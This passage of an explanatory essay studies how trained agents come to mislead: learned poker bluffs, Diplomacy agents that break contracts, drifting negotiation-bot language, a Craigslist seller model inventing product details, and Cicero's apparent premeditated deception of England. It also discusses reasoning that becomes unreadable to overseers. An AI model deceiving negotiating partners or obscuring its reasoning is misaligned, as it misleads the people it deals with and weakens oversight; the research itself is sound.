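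Without any information, the receiver misses both targets by 90° on average. If the sender revealed its target exactly, the receiver could hit its own target but would then miss the sender's by the angle between them. Complete honesty is therefore better for the sender than silence only if that angle is below 90°. In the experiments, useful signalling decreased as the angle grew and was negligible from 120° on.

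Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. The sender's score may rise in either case, so a higher score alone doesn't show which occurred. The researchers also report that self-interested agents learned to communicate in a slightly modified version of the negotiation game, so the failure in the original game doesn't apply to self-interested agents in general.

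In these experiments, manipulation was most successful in Taikun, probably because the opponent followed fixed rules and could not learn to ignore the announcements.

### Bluffing in poker

Bluffing can arise in poker even when the opponent isn't gullible. It doesn't require a special move, because a player can make the same bet with a strong or weak hand.

A tiny version of the game shows why self-play leads to bluffs. Two players each put one chip into the pot. Player 1 draws a high or a low card with equal probability, and Player 2 always has a middle card. Player 1 can either bet one more chip or check, in which case the higher card wins the pot. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 can either fold and lose the pot or match the bet and compare cards.

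Suppose Player 1 bets only with the high card. Player 2 soon learns to fold against every bet, so Player 1 wins one chip with the high card, loses one with the low card, and averages zero. Player 1 could then bet with the low card too and win a chip instead of losing one. Reward training therefore makes these bluffs more common, until Player 2 does better by matching some bets.

The two strategies balance when Player 1 bluffs with a third of the low cards, so that one bet in four is a bluff. Compared with folding, matching the bet then wins Player 2 three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, so Player 2 gains nothing by changing strategy. If Player 2 matches two thirds of the bets, bluffing and checking are equally good for Player 1's low cards. With these strategies, Player 1 averages a third of a chip per hand, whereas honest betting earned nothing.

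Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player Texas hold'em through self-play. It started by playing at random, had no examples of human play to imitate, and went on to beat professional players. Its strategy included bluffing, which must have come from self-play or from the planning it did during a hand.

Learned bluffing is the clearest evidence that an agent can discover misleading behaviour, but a bluff differs from a false claim about books. A bet puts chips at risk, so it isn't cheap talk and can influence an opponent even when one player's gain is the other's loss. A balanced bluff also stays profitable after the opponent expects it, whereas the false claim stops working once the partner sees through it. In the small game, Player 2 knows that exactly a quarter of the bets are bluffs and still loses a third of a chip per hand on average.

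### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn, then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced conversation with formal contracts covering the next turn. In one version, two agents can agree not to attack each other. In another, they agree on the exact moves both will make. The agents look for contracts that benefit both sides by simulating what might happen with and without each contract. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

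Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and wrote agents that break them. The simplest ignores its contracts when it chooses a move. A more calculating version assumes that the other agent will comply, simulates the next turn for several possible moves, and picks the one with the highest expected value, even if the contract forbids it. This version won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. It decides whether to comply only after it has agreed, so it is closer to promising without commitment than to lying.

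Two defences reduced the advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves with the highest value of

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is the punishing agent's chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the offender's, and *α* is the weight on hurting the offender. With *α* = 1, lowering the offender's chance by one point is worth as much as raising one's own by one point. When most of the players punished in this way, the calculating contract-breakers won less often than the punishers did.

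The last version kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds over many games against six punishing agents. The tuned agent honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers.

The agent kept almost all of its contracts, but it chose its few betrayals carefully. In the version with peace agreements, games with a betrayal lasted 101 turns on average, and the first betrayal came at turn 82 on average. The agent won 53.1% of those seven-player games. Punishment had made betrayal rare, but the agent still benefited from it. Punishing also puts the punishers at a disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues warn that learning agents might stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves.

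Human Diplomacy players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's structure rewards this pattern, so people and programs can arrive at it independently. This is plausible, but the network that selected their agents' moves was first trained to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Although its training data included no human messages, it may have picked up human habits of attacking and cooperating.

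### What the designers left to learning

The experiments differ in how much of the misleading behaviour the agents had to find for themselves.

| Agents | What made misleading possible | Partner in training | What training determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taikun trader | Three announcements added by the designers | A program that believed them | Which announcements to make, and when |
| Self-interested agents with symbols | Messages without fixed meaning | Another learner | Almost nothing, as the symbols stayed meaningless |
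| Poker program | The ordinary rules of betting | Copies of itself | When to bluff, and how often |
| Tuned contract-breaker | A contract-breaking routine written by the designers | Agents that punished it | When to start breaking contracts |

The poker program and the trader show that reward can produce misleading behaviour without human examples, if the necessary actions are available and are rewarded. They don't show that reward produced the misleading behaviour in the 2017 bots, which also had human examples.

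The amount of practice is another reason for caution. The Taikun trader played 1.5 million games to learn how to use ten actions, and the agents with invented symbols played 64 million. The 2017 learner had only 4,086 practice conversations and had to choose from a whole vocabulary. The comparison is loose because the trader's table treated every state separately, while a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Even so, a learner that started with random words would have had little chance of producing a sensible offer in so few conversations, let alone a successful ploy. The 2017 bots therefore almost certainly relied on sentences that imitation had already made likely.

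## Keeping self-play agents within human language

The 2017 bots learned to bargain in English by imitation, but reward training can gradually pull their language away from English. Suppose a bot types "ball ball" where a person would write "I'd like both balls", and its partner happens to give it both. Training then reinforces the odd message. If the partner is learning too, training also makes it more likely to answer "ball ball" with two balls, so the message is more likely to succeed next time. After thousands of such updates, the two copies can end up with an effective code that nobody else understands. They are especially likely to drop words that rarely affect the division, such as "please" and "the".

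### The 2017 exchange and the shutdown story

Slides by Lewis reproduce a conversation between two copies of the agent after reward training. One writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats "to me" until the message ends. The researchers responded by freezing one copy and mixing imitation updates into the reward training.

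Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explains that the researchers changed the training settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that the research continued. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports wrongly suggested that the company had acted out of fear. Pacific Standard had described the change by early July 2017, before the shutdown headlines. In that article, Batra said that bots given thousands of practice sessions with people would be no more likely to drift from English than people playing together.

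Batra discussed the subject again in 2026, when posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, set off similar alarm about secret bot languages. Batra told Kahn that people see intention in "things that have perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations".

Kahn still reads slightly too much into the code, describing it as the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate and translating one line as a request for three items. The repeated words may indicate a number, or they may be padding. The score did not reward brevity, and the messages are not brief. Other reward-trained agents have repeated words because their reward did not discourage it.

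Drift also appeared in other tasks. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes agents that learned to pick out an object in a picture by talking to each other. Changing the reward made their conversations easier to interpret, but drift remained the main problem.

### Freezing the partner and mixing in human examples

If the partner is a frozen copy, it keeps responding to messages as it learned to from people, so it cannot pick up new words from the learner. The learner can still find repetitive or odd messages that the copy happens to answer favourably.

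He and colleagues tested what happens without the imitation updates, using the item-division game and a task in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item advertised on Craigslist. A bot rewarded for getting a good price almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. Two other bots, one rewarded for fair deals and the other for long conversations, each used almost only three sentences. The bots' sentences were mostly recognisable English, but they hardly amounted to a conversation.

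Imitation updates counter this by repeatedly raising the probability of what people wrote. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied when to apply them in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. In one of their games, a speaker describes an object with six properties, such as shape and colour, and a listener reconstructs it. In the other, the listener uses an English caption to pick the right photograph out of ten. The researchers measured how well the listener in each game understood a speaker of the target language, so a private code did not help.

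Agents did best when they learned from all the human examples before starting self-play. A small version of the first game, with ten words for ten values of one property, shows why. Agents that began with human examples of some of the words used self-play to find sensible meanings for the rest. Agents that began with self-play invented a complete code, and the human examples then corrected only the words they covered, which left some pairs of words with the same meaning. Even when Lowe and colleagues started agents from invented languages with exactly the same structure as the target language, the agents needed three times as many human examples to reach 95% accuracy.

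In the photograph game, though, agents that started with human examples and then switched entirely to self-play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between imitation and self-play. For the alternating agents, each round of self-play usually reduced their understanding of human captions, and the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. Freezing the speaker helped a little, but the differences between the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold elsewhere.

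Both games are fully cooperative, so imitation and reward favor much the same behavior, but in a negotiation they often conflict. The agents that Kwon and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two gave away too much. Mixing in human examples therefore protects the agents' language but makes them somewhat worse at bargaining. It also preserves any misleading habits in the examples.

### Tying words to pictures

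In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift with a translation game. A sender translates a French photo caption into English, and a receiver that sees only the English translates it into German. Both agents first learn from human translations. During reward training, the sender gets a higher reward when the receiver assigns a higher probability to the correct German caption, while the receiver learns to translate whatever English the sender produces. Each photo also has an English caption written by a person, which makes it possible to check how the sender's English changes during training.

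The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Frozen sender, learning receiver | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and image matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and a language model of photo captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Reward, language model and image matching | 26.24 | 27.86 |

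Training on reward alone raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. One sender described an old man as "a old teaching", and the receiver still correctly wrote about an older man in German. Another used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where people had written "child", although "punk" never meant "child" in the training data. Senders also dropped most full stops and repeated words so much that Lee and colleagues had to cap message length.

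This kind of drift makes deception harder to judge. "A punk sits" is a false description of a photo of a child in ordinary English, but the receiver understands it correctly, so a count of false statements would include a lie that misled nobody. If a bot says "deal" and then does something else, the word may have lost its meaning in training, or the bot may be exploiting a partner that still interprets it in the usual way.

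To keep the English recognisable, Lee and colleagues added a second term to the sender's reward:

*R* = log *p*(German | English) + *β* log *p*(English)

The first probability comes from the receiver and the second from a separate language model trained on human text. The weight *β* sets how much plausible English counts. Rewarding plausible English removes most of the drift, but a plausible sentence can still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that uses "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

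Lee and colleagues therefore added a third term, based on a model that matches captions to photographs. A message gets a higher reward if it fits the photo, so calling a child a punk is now penalised. With both the language-model and image-matching terms, the English came within a point of its original score, and they no longer found swapped words like "punk". Most of the recovery came from the language model. Image matching added only about 1 point to that and did little on its own.

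The extra terms also improved the German, possibly because they kept the pair from settling on a clumsy code. So staying close to English didn't hurt the agents' performance in this game.

A negotiation has no photograph to check the bot's statements against, but a program could check them against the bot's private values. If the bot said "the books are worth 3 points to me" and its list gave a different value, the program could reduce the reward. That would discourage lies as well as drift, but it would not catch the bot demanding books that are worth nothing to it.

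### Re-teaching a copy

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) introduced another remedy, seeded iterated learning, which uses no human examples once reward training has begun. A copy of the agent, called the teacher, trains briefly for reward and then writes messages for many training scenarios. The original agent, the student, imitates these messages for a limited number of steps. A copy of the updated student then becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

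The method depends on keeping both stages short. If the teacher practises for too long, its language has already drifted by the time the student imitates it. A student that imitates only briefly tends to learn patterns that recur across many messages and to miss the teacher's odd habits. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

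Lu and colleagues tested the method on the translation game, using a different training algorithm. Training on reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Freezing the sender kept the English unchanged but raised the German score by only 5.3 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English.

They also tried mixing in human examples, which required a compromise between improving the German and stopping the drift. A low weight on the examples allowed a large gain in German but did not stop the drift. A high weight stopped it but left the German score 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. A moderate weight also stopped the drift and left the score only 0.9 points below.

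The agents remained prone to drift throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped re-teaching after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combined re-teaching with human examples because training on a mixture of self-play and human examples could collapse late in the run, and re-taught agents became worse at predicting human text.

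For a negotiator, re-teaching would probably preserve new tactics better than mixing, since nothing pulls the agent back towards human concessions. This would include misleading tactics, because a student tends to learn a bluff that its teacher uses regularly in ordinary English. The experiments cannot confirm this, because their agents always shared a goal.

### Choosing a move, then finding the words

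The remedies described so far let reward change how an agent writes, and then limit how far that writing drifts from human language. Another approach uses reward to change only what the agent decides to say. Cicero also separates planning from wording, though in a different way.

He and colleagues built their version on 6,682 conversations about Craigslist items, in which crowd workers played buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. The bot handles each turn in three steps. Hand-written rules reduce the other side's message to a coarse move, so "I am willing to pay $15" becomes *propose(price=15)*. A network then chooses a reply from fewer than ten types of move, with a price if needed. Finally, a search program finds a sentence that a person wrote for the same type of move in a similar context and inserts the new price.

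Reward training adjusts only the network that chooses the moves, not the wording, so it cannot produce "to me to me to me". The table compares this design with word-by-word bots in Craigslist negotiations with people. A price score of 1 means the bot got its full target price, and 0 means a price halfway between the listing and the buyer's target.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness (1–5) | Price score | Agreement |
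|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Words, rewarded for price | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Moves, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Moves, rewarded for price | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |
| Moves, imitation with hand-written pricing | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |

The reward-trained bots' perfect price scores must be based only on agreed deals, since most of their negotiations failed. As in the item-division game, the reward-trained bot with separate moves seemed more human-like but still did not compromise, and here it reached fewer deals than the word-by-word version. A simple rule of splitting the difference between the two sides' offers improved its bargaining more than reward training did.

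Reward can also lead to new strategies without changing any wording. When He and colleagues rewarded the move-choosing bot for long conversations, it learned to delay making an offer and ask questions. As a buyer, it phrased 42.4% of its messages as questions, compared with 30.2% for the other bots.

The borrowed sentences can also be false. He and colleagues encouraged the workers to embellish their items, and one buyer in the data pleads for a lower price because of a sick mother. A bot that retrieves such a sentence says something false even if reward played no part in choosing it. A sentence that was true when a person wrote it can also be false when the bot reuses it, because it described a different item.

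Yarats and Lewis had a network learn the moves instead of writing them by hand. For each pool of items, the network assigns every message to one of 50 codes. It learns codes that help predict the next reply and the final deal, rather than the words of the message itself, so messages with the same effect tend to share a code even if they look different. For example, when the pool is two books, one hat and two balls, "i would like the hat and 1 book" shares a code with a message that proposes the same deal from the other direction, in which the speaker keeps the hat and offers the other side a book and both balls.

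One network then learns to choose a code, and another learns to turn it into a sentence. Reward training changes only the choice of code. In negotiations with people, reward training raised the average score from 5.42 to 6.26, while the rating for language quality fell from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5. Planning by rollouts raised the score to 7.45, with a language rating of 3.55. The carefully tuned word-by-word bots scored somewhat lower on both measures, but their language didn't collapse either, so the design helps but isn't essential.

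Because the codes group messages by their effect, reward favours messages that move the other side towards a good deal, whether or not they are honest. Honest messages can do this too. In one printed negotiation between two bots, the bot that plans with codes values the book at 9, the hat at 1 and the balls at nothing. It writes that the balls are worthless and that it needs the hat and the book, which is roughly true. It later gives up the hat but keeps the book, scoring 9 to the other side's 10.

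### Learning from recorded conversations

An agent can also learn from reward without self-play. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded conversations, each labelled with its outcome, so during training the agent has no partner to develop a private code with or pester into agreement.

As with the Taikun trader, training estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action, which here means sending message *a* at point *s* in a conversation. It moves each estimate towards

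*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The symbols mean the same as in the trader's formula. The trader used the value of the action it took next, but this formula uses the highest value among the replies *a*′ that the agent could send. This lets the agent combine parts of different recordings. If one seller opened firmly but later gave in, and another opened weakly but later held firm, the estimates can favour opening firmly and staying firm.

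The maximum is also the method's weak point. Most possible strings of words never occur in the recordings, so the estimates for them are little better than guesses. Some will be far too high, and the maximum selects those. An offline agent can't try such a message and find out that it fails, as an agent in live practice would, so it has to stay close to messages that people might have sent.

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the Craigslist seller. They further trained GPT-2, a pretrained language model, on the recorded conversations. At each turn, the model generates five messages and the program draws five possible prices. The program estimates the value of each of the 25 combinations and picks one at random, favoring those with higher estimates. The reward for a sale is 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the listed price, and a rejected offer loses 20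 points.

The best version closed 88.7% of its negotiations against five kinds of program playing the buyer and earned an average of 67% of the listed price, counting failures as zero. The same language model without value estimates closed 32.9% and earned 21%. A 2017-style bot trained with rewards closed 78.1% but earned only 28%. Sixteen people negotiated with a simpler version and rated it 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.50 for the plain language model. These ratings are weak evidence of how well it would bargain with people.

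Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, estimate values for single words instead of whole messages. Their agent chooses each word with probability

*π*(*a* | *h*) ∝ *π*ᵦ(*a* | *h*) × exp(*β*[*Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*)])

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *π*ᵦ is a model trained to imitate the recordings, and *V*(*h*) is the estimated value of the current position. The multiplier *β* sets how strongly value counts. Suppose the imitation model gives "deal" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and "no" is worth 1.5 points more. With *β* = 1, the odds of "no" grow by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and its probability rises to 75%. The formula has the same form as the anchor policy's, so a word with zero probability under the imitation model stays at zero. In practice the imitation model gives a tiny probability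 even to absurd words that people never use in a given situation, so Snell and colleagues also train the agent to assign low values to words that don't appear in the data.

Within these limits the agent can still change its behaviour a lot. In one experiment it asks questions to identify a picture, and loses a point for every turn. People were already good at this, so offline training barely improved on imitation, with an average score of −5.21 against −5.25. Snell and colleagues then deducted 2 points whenever the other speaker answered yes or no. The imitation model fell to −10.85, while the offline agent learned to ask other kinds of questions and scored −5.57. The recordings contained enough of these questions to learn from. Snell and colleagues caution that the method may fail when the data is very poor for the task.

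An offline negotiator is therefore unlikely to repeat a demand endlessly, as the 2017 bots did, unless people in its training data did so and benefited. It should mostly select its misleading tactics from those people used, though it can still combine familiar steps into a ploy that no single person used.

A printed conversation shows how this can go wrong. The advertisement says only that the iPhone is in great condition and that its owner has upgraded to a newer one. CHAI tells the buyer that the phone comes with a charger, that it came new from an Apple store and that the seller used it for just a month. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful".

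Reward may not have caused these inventions. In another example, people asked about the utilities for a flat whose listing says the tenant pays for them. The plain language model replied that the rent included them, while CHAI correctly said that it didn't. Crowd workers who played sellers had no real phone or flat and often had to make up answers, so a model that imitates them will do the same. Value training on the recordings also does little to discourage false answers. No buyer ever collected a phone and found the charger missing, so a false promise that helped to close a sale is rated as highly as a true one.

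### Drift in reward-trained language models

Today's language models start with far better English than the 2017 bots did, but reward training can still change it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly use non-standard, ungrammatical and occasionally illegible language. It attributes this to training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a final answer is correct. This reward doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning that the model writes before answering. In one example, both the style of the reasoning and the meaning of its terms changed. Imitation training on complete examples prevents this by penalising the model for departing from the reasoning in the examples as well as the answers.

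The cause resembles the one in 2017, except that the model is now its own partner. The same network writes the reasoning and then reads it to produce the answer, so every update changes both abilities. The 2017 researchers froze the reader, but doing that here would freeze the writer too.

The anchor policy is still used. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains a model on tasks that the model sets itself, and measures how far it has moved from a frozen copy of the starting model. A strong penalty for moving away limits drift, but it also limits what the model can gain from reward, much as using many human examples does in the translation game.

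Drift from human language is now largely manageable in messages that people read. Designers can train against a partner that understands only English, penalise departures from human text or prevent the reward from influencing the wording. Private reasoning is harder to protect, because reward training can improve the final answer while making the reasoning that leads to it less readable. A negotiator trained this way could write fluent English to the other side while its reasoning became difficult to follow. Researchers would then lose one of the few places they could look for the purpose behind a misleading offer.

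## How Cicero joined imitated language to self-play strategy in Diplomacy

Each of Cicero's plans is a list of moves on a board, so it is easier to inspect than a language model's private reasoning. Meta's researchers trained the system in two parts. One learned to write messages by imitating people, and the other learned to value positions and moves through self-play without messages. The researchers therefore never used reward to train Cicero's wording, but people who played against it accused it of betraying them.

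The seven players in Diplomacy take the roles of European powers before the First World War and move armies and fleets among 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit, including another player's. Units with equal support usually block each other, so a player without allies makes little progress. Before each main turn, players negotiate privately in pairs.

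### Messages labelled with moves

Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included conversation, totaling 12.9 million messages. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), already pretrained on internet text, to predict each message. The model reads the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board position, the recent moves and a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5. During play, the researchers set this rating to 5 so that the model would imitate better players (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

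Imitation alone would have produced a fluent player that had no plan and was easy to trick. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training data, such messages follow real agreements, so a model that imitates human moves may leave Paris even if that is a blunder. The 2017 bots had a similar problem when they took "I agree" as a sign that a deal was near.

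The researchers therefore gave the dialogue model an extra input called an intent. It lists the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make, now and over the next few turns, if the conversation stopped after the message. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with its partner's support, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The earlier haggling bot by He and colleagues also separated moves from wording, but its moves were things to say, such as proposing a price. Cicero's planner chooses orders for units, and the dialogue model turns them into conversation.

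The human messages were not labeled with intents, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations and used its predictions as labels. The moves that players later made would have been poor labels, because someone who promised support may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message.

The researchers trained this labelling model only on turns that looked truthful. They used a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, they cut the conversation off after it and added an invented line from each player saying they had entered the orders discussed, so that the labelling model would treat the message as agreed. On a small test set, 97% of its predictions included the moves that the message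 described, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

As a result, many human lies probably received honest labels. If a player promised to support an ally into Belgium and then attacked Belgium, the label would show the support rather than the attack, so the dialogue model would learn to write that promise when the plan was to keep it. The designers trained the labelling model on a truthful subset of the data, but the dialogue model still learned from messages by people who were lying, although *AI Deception* states that Cicero was trained on the truthful subset.

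Some deceptive messages may have been labelled with the sender's real plan, because the labelling model had access to the sender's conversations with everyone else when it predicted their moves. If the sender had just arranged with Germany to attack England and then reassured England, the label might show the attack. The dialogue model would then learn to write reassuring messages when an attack was planned. It is unclear how often this happened. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans were a weakness, because people rarely announce them honestly and the model had few examples to learn from.

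### Where the plans came from during play

In a real game, the planner supplies the intent. For the current turn, Cicero's part of the intent is the action it plans to play. The recipient's part is the move that would help Cicero most, chosen from those that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might propose. Cicero can therefore ask for a favour while describing its own orders accurately.

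Cicero's moves for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflects what a person might have promised in the same position. The planner has not calculated whether keeping the promise would benefit Cicero.

Two expert players judged unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but no intents and 76% for one given only the conversation. Both experts belonged to the research team, but they did not know which model had written each message.

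### Planning with piKL

The planner has to predict what six people will do and choose orders that work well against those predictions. It uses an algorithm called piKL, which applies the anchor-policy formula given earlier to every player. Here the anchor policy predicts human moves from both the board and the conversation. In round *t* of the calculation, piKL gives each player a new policy:

*π*′ₜ(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) / *λ*)

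It then mixes the new policy into its running prediction:

*π*ₜ = ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *π*ₜ₋₁ + (1 / *t*) × *π*′ₜ

Here *τ*(*a*) is the anchor policy's probability for action *a*, and *Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) is the action's expected score against the other players' predicted policies. The second formula makes the running prediction a plain average of the policies from all rounds so far.

Suppose England has agreed to withdraw a fleet, and the anchor policy gives the withdrawal a probability of 60%. If withdrawing is worth 2 percentage points more of the final score to England than attacking, and *λ* is 0.02, the odds of 60 to 40 grow by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7. The new policy therefore has England withdrawing about 80% of the time. Cicero's best response may then change, which would change the value of England's options in the next round.

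The larger the anchor strength *λ*, the more likely Cicero predicts people are to do what the conversation suggests rather than whatever serves them best. The right value for a given opponent is unknown, so Cicero draws *λ* at random each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then scales it according to how uncertain the position is.

The planner discounts a promise if breaking it would benefit the speaker, and has no separate component for detecting lies. In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England refuses to trust it, Cicero expects an attack and attacks first. If England also asks it to move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are.

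To choose its own orders, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score and *λ* is 0.003. The anchor policy has read Cicero's promises, so the second term favours keeping them. The first term does not account for lost trust, because the network that estimates future scores cannot see the conversation.

If the anchor policy gives a 50% probability to the promised move and 1% to a betrayal, then at a *λ* of 0.003 the promised move has an advantage of 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012. Cicero will break the promise if doing so adds more than 1.2 percentage points to its expected score, in a game where the average player scores 14.3%. At a *λ* of 0.3, the largest value used for predicting other players, the advantage would exceed the score for winning the whole game. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the smaller value so that Cicero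 could depart from the most human-like move when that move was weak.

### Self-play in silence

Both formulas need an estimate of how good a position is. Human games provided only about 100,000 final results, a noisy guide to the value of a mid-game position. Self-play can supply far more, but Meta's researchers had found that agents trained from scratch played badly with people in the version of Diplomacy without messages. They therefore started with a network that imitated human moves and kept its policy close to a fixed anchor policy during self-play.

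Simulating conversations would have required a huge amount of computation during training, so the copies sent no messages. Their anchor policy predicted the moves of all seven players together. In human games, a German unit often supports a French attack because the two players arranged it. Predicting their moves together can preserve this coordination without simulating the conversation behind it.

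Self-play could therefore teach Cicero the value of attacking a neighbour whose border is undefended, but not how to write a message that persuades the neighbour to leave it that way.

### Filters on the finished messages

The dialogue model made many mistakes, such as contradicting itself or describing impossible moves. Sixteen classifiers for detecting nonsense together filtered out 53% of the messages it generated in the tournament games. The model also tended to invent details about a personal life and earlier games, which real players often discuss. To reduce this, the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet".

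Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's intended action noticeably less likely, using a model to estimate the action's likelihood before and after each message. When the researchers checked 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero, only 20 contradicted its plan. The filter caught 65% of these but also rejected 24% of the other 993.

The value filter is the most relevant to deception. The researchers wanted it to stop Cicero from revealing damaging information, just as a player of rock-paper-scissors shouldn't announce "rock". Cicero generates eight possible messages, predicts how the recipient would act after reading each one, and estimates its own resulting score. If the estimates differ enough, it removes the three messages with the lowest scores and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers set the threshold so that Cicero would remove messages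 about 15% of the time. In 127 test situations, when experts preferred one message over another, they chose the one that had passed the filter 62% of the time.

Here, expected reward influences Cicero's wording, even though reward did not train it. The influence is much weaker than in the 2017 planner, which always sent the best of ten messages. Cicero chooses at random from five of eight messages, which can make a type of message at most 1.6 times as common. But the filter tends to remove a message that warns a victim and keep one that leaves the victim unsuspecting, and it does not check whether the recipient ends up with a true belief.

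### Forty anonymous games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the researchers did not tell them that one of their opponents was a program. Games ended no later than the end of the game year 1908. If nobody won outright, players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held, so a player with 12 centres scored four times as much as a player with 6.

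Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The two averages are linked because the seven scores in each game add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, the other six players must average 12.4%. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result. However, Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who reported playing Cicero three times and doing better than it twice, thought its opponents varied widely in skill.

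Nobody identified Cicero as a program during the games, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that its errors drew little attention because players were under time pressure and because people make similar mistakes.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Lewis, who had also worked on the 2017 bots, made a stronger claim in a post quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. He said Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but added that "sometimes it changes its mind". The team gave the same explanation on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official, and Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on Cicero, wrote there that it had only ever "lied" by accident.

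Peter Park, the lead researcher on *AI Deception*, told Courthouse News that the claim of honesty had sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". Park and colleagues examined the published game transcripts and found what they describe as premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. The misleading messages in their examples probably arose in different ways.

The most serious example of deception comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero planned the lie and didn't simply change its plans, because it plotted with Germany before it reassured England. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this interpretation as settled.

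The order of the messages makes the designers' explanation hard to accept. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could have dropped the attack just before reassuring England and returned to it just afterwards, but that timing would be a big coincidence.

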